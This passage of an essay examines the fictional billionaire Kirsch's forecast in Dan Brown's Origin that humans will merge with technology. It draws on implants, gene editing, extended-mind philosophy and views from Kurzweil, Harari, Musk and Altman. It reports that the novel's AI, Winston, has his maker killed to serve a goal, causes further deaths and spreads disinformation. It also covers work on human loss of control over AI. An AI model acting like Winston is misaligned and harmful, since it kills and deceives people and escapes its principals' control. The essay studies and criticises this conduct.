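Kirsch supports his forecast by citing technologies that had already begun to enter the body, or soon might, such as computer chips in the brain, nanobots that eat cholesterol, and the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

Brain implants already exist, and most treat illness or disability. More than 160,000 people had received deep brain stimulators by 2019, mainly for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders. The number of cochlear implants, which stimulate a nerve rather than the brain, passed one million in about 2022. Far fewer people have the kind of chip Kirsch probably has in mind, which reads brain signals and sends them to a computer. Elon Musk's company Neuralink first implanted one in a person in January 2024. By September 2025 it had reported twelve recipients, all with severe paralysis, who used the implants to move a cursor or control other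 devices by thought.

These are remarkable treatments, but they restore abilities that most people already have. Kirsch also cites reading glasses, and corrective lenses have long been placed inside the body as well. Surgeons first implanted an artificial lens in 1949 and now do so in millions of cataract operations a year. The patients see better and are still considered human.

Cholesterol-eating nanobots are still fictional. The closest work is probably on magnetically steered capsules that carry drugs through blood vessels. Researchers at ETH Zurich had tested these capsules in large animals by 2025.

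Gene editing has advanced furthest since the novel came out. In late 2023 British and American regulators approved Casgevy, a treatment for sickle cell disease. Technicians edit a patient's blood-forming cells outside the body, and doctors then return them. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia announced that they had treated a baby with an edit designed for his rare mutation. Neither treatment aims to change eggs or sperm, so patients are unlikely to pass the edits on to their children.

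CRISPR can also make changes that children inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a court later sent him to prison. The twins may pass the altered genes on to any children they have. CRISPR is the only item on Kirsch's list that meets the test of inheritance, but the children would inherit altered DNA, not the editing tool, which breaks down after making the change.

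### Does it matter what is inside the body?

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a mind can extend beyond the skull. Their best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while a woman named Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that if Inga's memory counts as part of her mind, Otto's notebook should count as part of his, provided that he always has it with him and trusts it automatically.

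If they are right, people can merge with technology without the physical fusion Kirsch predicts. A phone used as memory would already be part of its owner's mind, and implanting it would only make it harder to lose. In a 2025 *Nature Communications* article, "Extending Minds with Generative AI", Clark applies the idea to today's AI and argues that people have always built thinking systems out of brains and tools. He mentions evidence that human Go players made more original moves after superhuman Go programs appeared, a change in thinking that involved no implants.

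Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, a response to Rainey and Hochberg, doesn't think easy access and trust are enough to make a technology part of its user's mind. The paper ranks human–AI relations on five levels. At the lowest, a person uses AI for a task and could stop using it without changing any mental habits. At the highest, person and machine maintain shared memories over time, and each can revise what the other holds. Shi considers AI that helps people organise their thinking common today but finds no established case of the highest level. On this view, a navigation app can be indispensable and still remain outside the mind, because its records never become part of how its user remembers their life.

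Shi's standard is stricter than Clark and Chalmers's and seems better suited to a claim as strong as fusion. It also rules out an argument in *Instrumental succession*, which claims that humans and AI have already merged, partly because language models consist of patterns drawn from human thought. A diary also consists of its writer's thoughts, but that alone doesn't make the writer and the diary one being.

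Neither standard concerns species. Shi points out that a combination could become a single mind without becoming a unit of selection, or vice versa. Otto and his notebook may share a mind, but they do not reproduce as a unit, since any daughter of his would have to start her own notebook. People have stored memories outside their heads since they first wrote on clay more than five thousand years ago, and they are still *Homo sapiens*.

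## Kirsch's optimism beside transhumanist and AI-futurist thought

Kirsch's last premise is that humanity's fusion with technology will be good for us. Near the end of the recording, he supports it with a list of benefits, which Frederick and Reid quote from pages 411 and 412. He predicts that environmental technology will give billions of people drinking water, nutritious food and clean energy. Genomic medicine, which uses knowledge of a patient's DNA, will wipe out diseases such as the cancer that is killing him. Vital resources will become so abundant that nobody will need to fight wars over them.

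Almost none of this requires a merger. A desalination plant supplies the same water whether or not the people drinking it have brain implants, and a patient cured by gene editing is still *Homo sapiens*. Someone could want everything on the list and still refuse an implant. To support his premise, Kirsch needs a benefit that people can get only by merging with technology, and the list doesn't include one.

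The promise of peace is also weaker than it sounds. The world already grows enough food for everyone, yet UN agencies estimate that about 673 million people went hungry in 2024, so plenty doesn't guarantee that everyone gets a share. Kirsch promises an end only to wars over resources, though his audience could easily think he means all wars. People also fight for other reasons. Ávila, who shoots Kirsch, holds him responsible for the murder of his family, according to the study guide SuperSummary's *Important Quotes*.

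### The closing prayer

Kirsch ends his talk oddly for a militant atheist, with a prayer: "May our philosophies keep pace with our technologies." He also asks that compassion keep pace with power and that love, rather than fear, drive the change. In a passage from the same part of the talk, quoted in Goodreads' *Origin Quotes*, he urges listeners to put their faith in human creativity and love.

Kirsch prays that philosophy will keep up with technology, which implies that it might not. The prayer therefore makes his forecast conditional, since the merger will be good if human wisdom grows fast enough. That is easier to believe than an unconditional forecast, but nothing in the E-Wave simulation shows whether wisdom will grow that fast.

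If Kirsch is right about rapid change, his hope that ethics will keep pace with technology is less likely to come true. Earlier in the talk he tells the audience that we now measure scientific progress in months, but he offers no evidence that ethics is speeding up. Faster technological growth makes his date of 2050 more plausible but gives philosophers less time to respond.

A defender could reply that ethics doesn't need to move as fast as technology, because old principles often cover new inventions. Nobody needed a new moral theory to see that it is wrong to poison people with a newly discovered chemical. But merging with technology would raise some hard questions. For example, if an implant changes what a person wants, it is unclear how much weight to give their later statement that they are glad to have it.

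### Kurzweil, Harari, Musk and Altman

Transhumanists hold that people may and should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. The best known of them is probably the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *Novelistic Truth*, the philosophy professor Diem-Lane describes Kirsch's vision as utopian and "Kurzweilian". Kurzweil has long predicted a singularity in 2045, only five years before technology fills Kirsch's chart, and he told Science Friday in an interview about his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, that he was keeping to that date. TWiT's *Beyond AGI* reports that he expects merging with AI to make people "a million times smarter" by then. Kirsch's list includes no benefit of this kind, which people could get only by merging.

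Kurzweil hasn't softened his view since. TED Radio Hour's *It's only a matter of time before your mind merges with AI* (2025) takes its title from his prediction. In September 2026 he joined Subsense, a Californian startup that wants to put a computer interface in the brain by having people inhale nanoparticles. He said at the announcement that the ultimate aim was to merge the smartphone with the brain (Fortune, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, 2026). Smartphones also come first in Kirsch's list of devices that will move inside us.

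Kurzweil's evidence is better than Kirsch's. He has charted 81 years of computing, from relays through transistors to integrated circuits, and gets a straight line on a logarithmic graph, which means steady exponential growth. These are real measurements of a defined quantity, computing power for a given price, but cheaper computing doesn't by itself connect a computer to a brain. BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be* objects that his forecast requires a far better understanding of intelligence and of how people could merge with machines. Kurzweil can answer that smarter AI will supply the understanding. Kelly would call that thinkism, because somebody still has to test the implants on living people.

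The historian Yuval Noah Harari warns about similar trends. In *Homo Deus* (2016), he suggests that a small elite may upgrade itself while most people lose their economic and political value, and that people may hand their decisions to algorithms that know them better than they know themselves. He calls these scenarios possibilities rather than prophecies, and invites readers who dislike them to act to prevent them. In the Thought Leader column, Olivier names Harari alongside today's transhumanists as anticipating what Kirsch sees. The comparison is fair with regard to the trends, but it is misleading about Harari's attitude toward them. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Harari argued that AI is an agent rather than a tool, and compared it to a knife that can decide whether to cut salad or commit murder.

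Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argue more defensively that people should merge with AI so that it doesn't leave them behind. Musk said at a Neuralink event in 2019 that even a benign AI would outpace people, and that a fast link between brain and computer would let them "go along for the ride". In April 2025 he posted that humanity increasingly appears to be a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and is then no longer needed. Kirsch calls humans "incubators" (p. 408, quoted in Zwart).

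Altman had used the bootloader image himself in "The Merge", an essay he posted two months after *Origin* came out. He wrote that humans could either start up digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out what a successful merger looks like. He thought a merger was probably our "best-case scenario" and had already begun with phones and social media. He sounded more relaxed in "The Gentle Singularity", published in June 2025, where he expected many people to go on living much as they do now while some would choose to "plug in". He also has a business interest in the idea, since OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a brain-interface company he co-founded, in January 2026.

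| | Is the merger inevitable? | Is it desirable? | Who controls it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirsch | Yes, by about 2050 | Yes, if wisdom keeps pace | Increasingly the machines |
| Kurzweil | Yes, by 2045 | Yes, it is the goal | Individuals, once the technology is cheap |
| Harari | No | He sees grave dangers | An elite or the algorithms, unless people act |
| Musk | No, each person may choose | Yes, as a way to keep up | The person with the implant, he hopes |
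| Altman | It has begun, but going further is a choice | Probably the best case (2017); a matter of choice (2025) | He wants control of superintelligence spread widely |

People may still struggle to keep up, because a faster connection doesn't make the brain itself faster. If the machine does nearly all the thinking, the person attached to it may have little to add and may only "go along for the ride" as a passenger. Musk has suggested that people would supply the will, much as basic drives now direct the more recently evolved parts of the brain. That role would be important if the machine's goals stayed subordinate to the person's, but the implant can't guarantee this, because a link that carries a person's wishes to a machine may also carry the machine's influence back.

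Musk and Altman also run companies that are building the AI they want people to keep up with. Olivier mentions that Musk recently warned in court of a "Terminator situation" in which AI could kill us all. Either man could say that others would carry on if he stopped. That is probably true, but it is at least as good a reason for agreeing to slow down as for merging with AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call, signed by Harari, to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

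Kurzweil gives the most optimistic answer about control. He expects brain interfaces to start out expensive and then reach nearly everyone, as mobile phones did. But phone owners don't control the software on their phones. A company that can change how a phone works overnight could do the same to an implant, which the owner couldn't put away like a phone.

### Who would be in charge?

Kirsch deals with control almost in passing. In Zwart's summary of page 410, he predicts that machines like Winston will soon make the decisions and increasingly serve their own wishes. This is a strange prediction for an optimistic forecast, and the plot illustrates what it might mean.

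Winston has Kirsch killed to get him the enormous audience he wanted, which suggests that a capable machine may serve a goal at its maker's expense. SuperSummary also holds Winston responsible for the deaths of two of the three religious leaders who saw the preview. A generous reader might say that Kirsch was dying anyway and would have approved of his own killing, but the two leaders did not want to be part of his publicity.

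Langdon first thinks that Kirsch should have programmed Winston with a moral rule such as "Thou shalt not kill". He then realises, as Zwart notes, that the problem is more than one missing instruction. Winston also spreads conspiracy theories online, and suspicion falls on an innocent bishop. A ban on killing would not have prevented this, and if lying were banned too, Winston could still have looked for another method. Each added rule removes a particular method but leaves in place the goal that makes it attractive.

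Kirsch could reply that this is a problem with separate machines, and that a merger would solve it because nobody can be betrayed by a part of himself, but Winston's example weakens that argument. Langdon's headset conducts sound through bone, so Winston's voice seems to come from inside his head, and he and Vidal come to rely on it for nearly everything. "We're in your hands, Winston," one of them tells him. This closeness makes them easier to steer without bringing Winston's goals any nearer to theirs.

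Zwart reads the whole novel as a reversal of this kind. Using Hegel's account of a master who comes to depend on his servant, he concludes that the book is about the decline of human autonomy more than the end of religion. This fits the plot better than Kirsch's own prediction does. Still, Zwart sees the novel moving toward reconciliation rather than despair, with philosophy, the humanities and religion helping to guide technology. He quotes a passage on page 455 that gives Christianity a role in building a moral framework. This hope resembles Kirsch's prayer, and it leaves the same uncertainty about whether these guides can keep up with technology.

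The physicist Max Tegmark published *Life 3.0* a few weeks before *Origin* came out. GeekWire quotes him on what he calls an "enslaved god", an immensely powerful AI under full human control. He thinks building one would be a huge mistake, because the controllers' noble goals could turn into horrible ones within a few generations. By his reasoning, even a perfectly obedient Winston could become dangerous if he passed to people with worse goals.

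In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argue that people could lose control even if AI systems obey and their owners mean no harm. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and take part. That dependence weakens as AI becomes able to do more of this. A company that keeps human staff may lose to a cheaper rival that doesn't, and a government that raises its money from AI firms has less need to please voters who no longer earn wages. Losses in one area then make the others worse, because wealth buys political influence and governments write the rules of the economy. Each step can look sensible to the people taking it, but the result may be irreversible.

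This is close to absorption as the losing side would see it. Technology could fill Kirsch's chart this way, without violence or implants, while people went on living inside a system that no longer needed their agreement. Kirsch might say that they would still be part of the system that had won, but they could have very little say in what it did.

Kulveit and his colleagues argue that people couldn't rely on their votes or their ownership of AI companies, because both are worth something only while institutions uphold them, and those institutions would be changing too. Oil states are a partial comparison, since their governments also depend less on taxing wages. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that the outcome isn't fixed, and that the strength of a country's institutions before the money arrives matters a great deal.

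### Critical posthumanists

Critical posthumanists deny that a sharp line separates humans from their tools, other animals and surroundings. Even so, Herbrechter (2026), in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, rejects the kind of story Kirsch tells, in which we used to be human and are now turning into something else by becoming technology. He classes that story as transhumanism. In his view, people became what they are through their entanglement with other species and with tools, so there was never a purely human species for technology to absorb.

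He also distrusts the word "we", complaining that the unelected leaders of a few giant technology companies think they can decide where "we" are going. This brings to mind Kirsch, a billionaire who asks "Where are we going?" and answers on behalf of the whole species in a livestream.

Herbrechter's view explains why Kirsch has trouble separating human influence from technological influence on his chart. It is less helpful to someone deciding whether to accept an implant. A hearing aid and a chip controlled by an employer are both forms of entanglement, but most people would want the hearing aid and refuse the chip. Herbrechter says decisions should serve as many of the planet's inhabitants as possible, human and nonhuman, but people who accept that standard could still disagree about nearly every device.

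Scholars who apply posthumanism to *Origin* view the merger more favorably. In *Technium and Posthuman Becoming*, Inbaraj (2023) also claims the label of critical posthumanism, but presents people as evolving into posthuman beings through symbiosis with the technium. Herbrechter would probably call that transhumanism. Olivier says in his column that, unlike Kurzweil, he is a posthumanist, but he doesn't argue there against becoming a cyborg and remarks that some readers would revel in it.

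Olivier is much warier in his later essay, *AI and the Sublime*. He thinks AI is so unlike us that nobody can predict how it will behave, and he compares Winston's lack of remorse to a psychopath's. He also fears that people may model their conduct on such amoral power. Olivier doesn't use these concerns to argue against merging, but they would make a good case against it. If he is right, people would be joining themselves to something they can't understand, and might grow more like it.

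### What Dan Brown thinks

Mind Matters' *In Dan Brown's AI Hype Novel, the Hero Stumbles Onto God* (2020) quotes the mathematician John Lennox, who finds it hard to separate Brown's assumptions from those of his main characters. Brown's interviews help distinguish them. He said in KPBS's *Dan Brown Pits Creationism Against Science In His Latest Novel, 'Origin'* (2017) that he creates characters to argue two points of view, and that he is more of an agnostic than an atheist.

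Brown was also less sure than Kirsch about technology. Before the book came out, he told St. Louis Public Radio that the scientists he had spoken to "really disagree about whether it will be a boon for humanity". He said AI might help with scarcity and pollution, but people might also use it to do harm. He was most interested in whether a self-aware machine, brought up alone in the dark, would invent stories about its creator.

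Brown made a bolder forecast about religion at the Frankfurt Book Fair in October 2017. He predicted that people would become enormously interconnected over the next decade and would begin to find spiritual experience in one another. The need for a God who judges us would shrink and eventually disappear, he said, and "some form of global consciousness" would become our divinity. He gave no date for the disappearance of God.

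Brown shares Kirsch's faith in love. In The Day's *Dan Brown talks religion, science and his new novel*, he says he is an optimist because we have plenty of technologies that could destroy the planet and we don't use them that way. That record is encouraging but short, since nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945. Few governments have had them in that time, so the record may also be a poor guide to technologies that many more people can use.

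By 2025 Brown had moved on to human consciousness. In PBS News Hour's *Dan Brown on his new thriller, 'The Secret of Secrets'* (2025), he listed artificial intelligence among the big topics he had already written about and said that consciousness was bigger than all of them. Brain implants return in the new novel as part of a secret CIA project.
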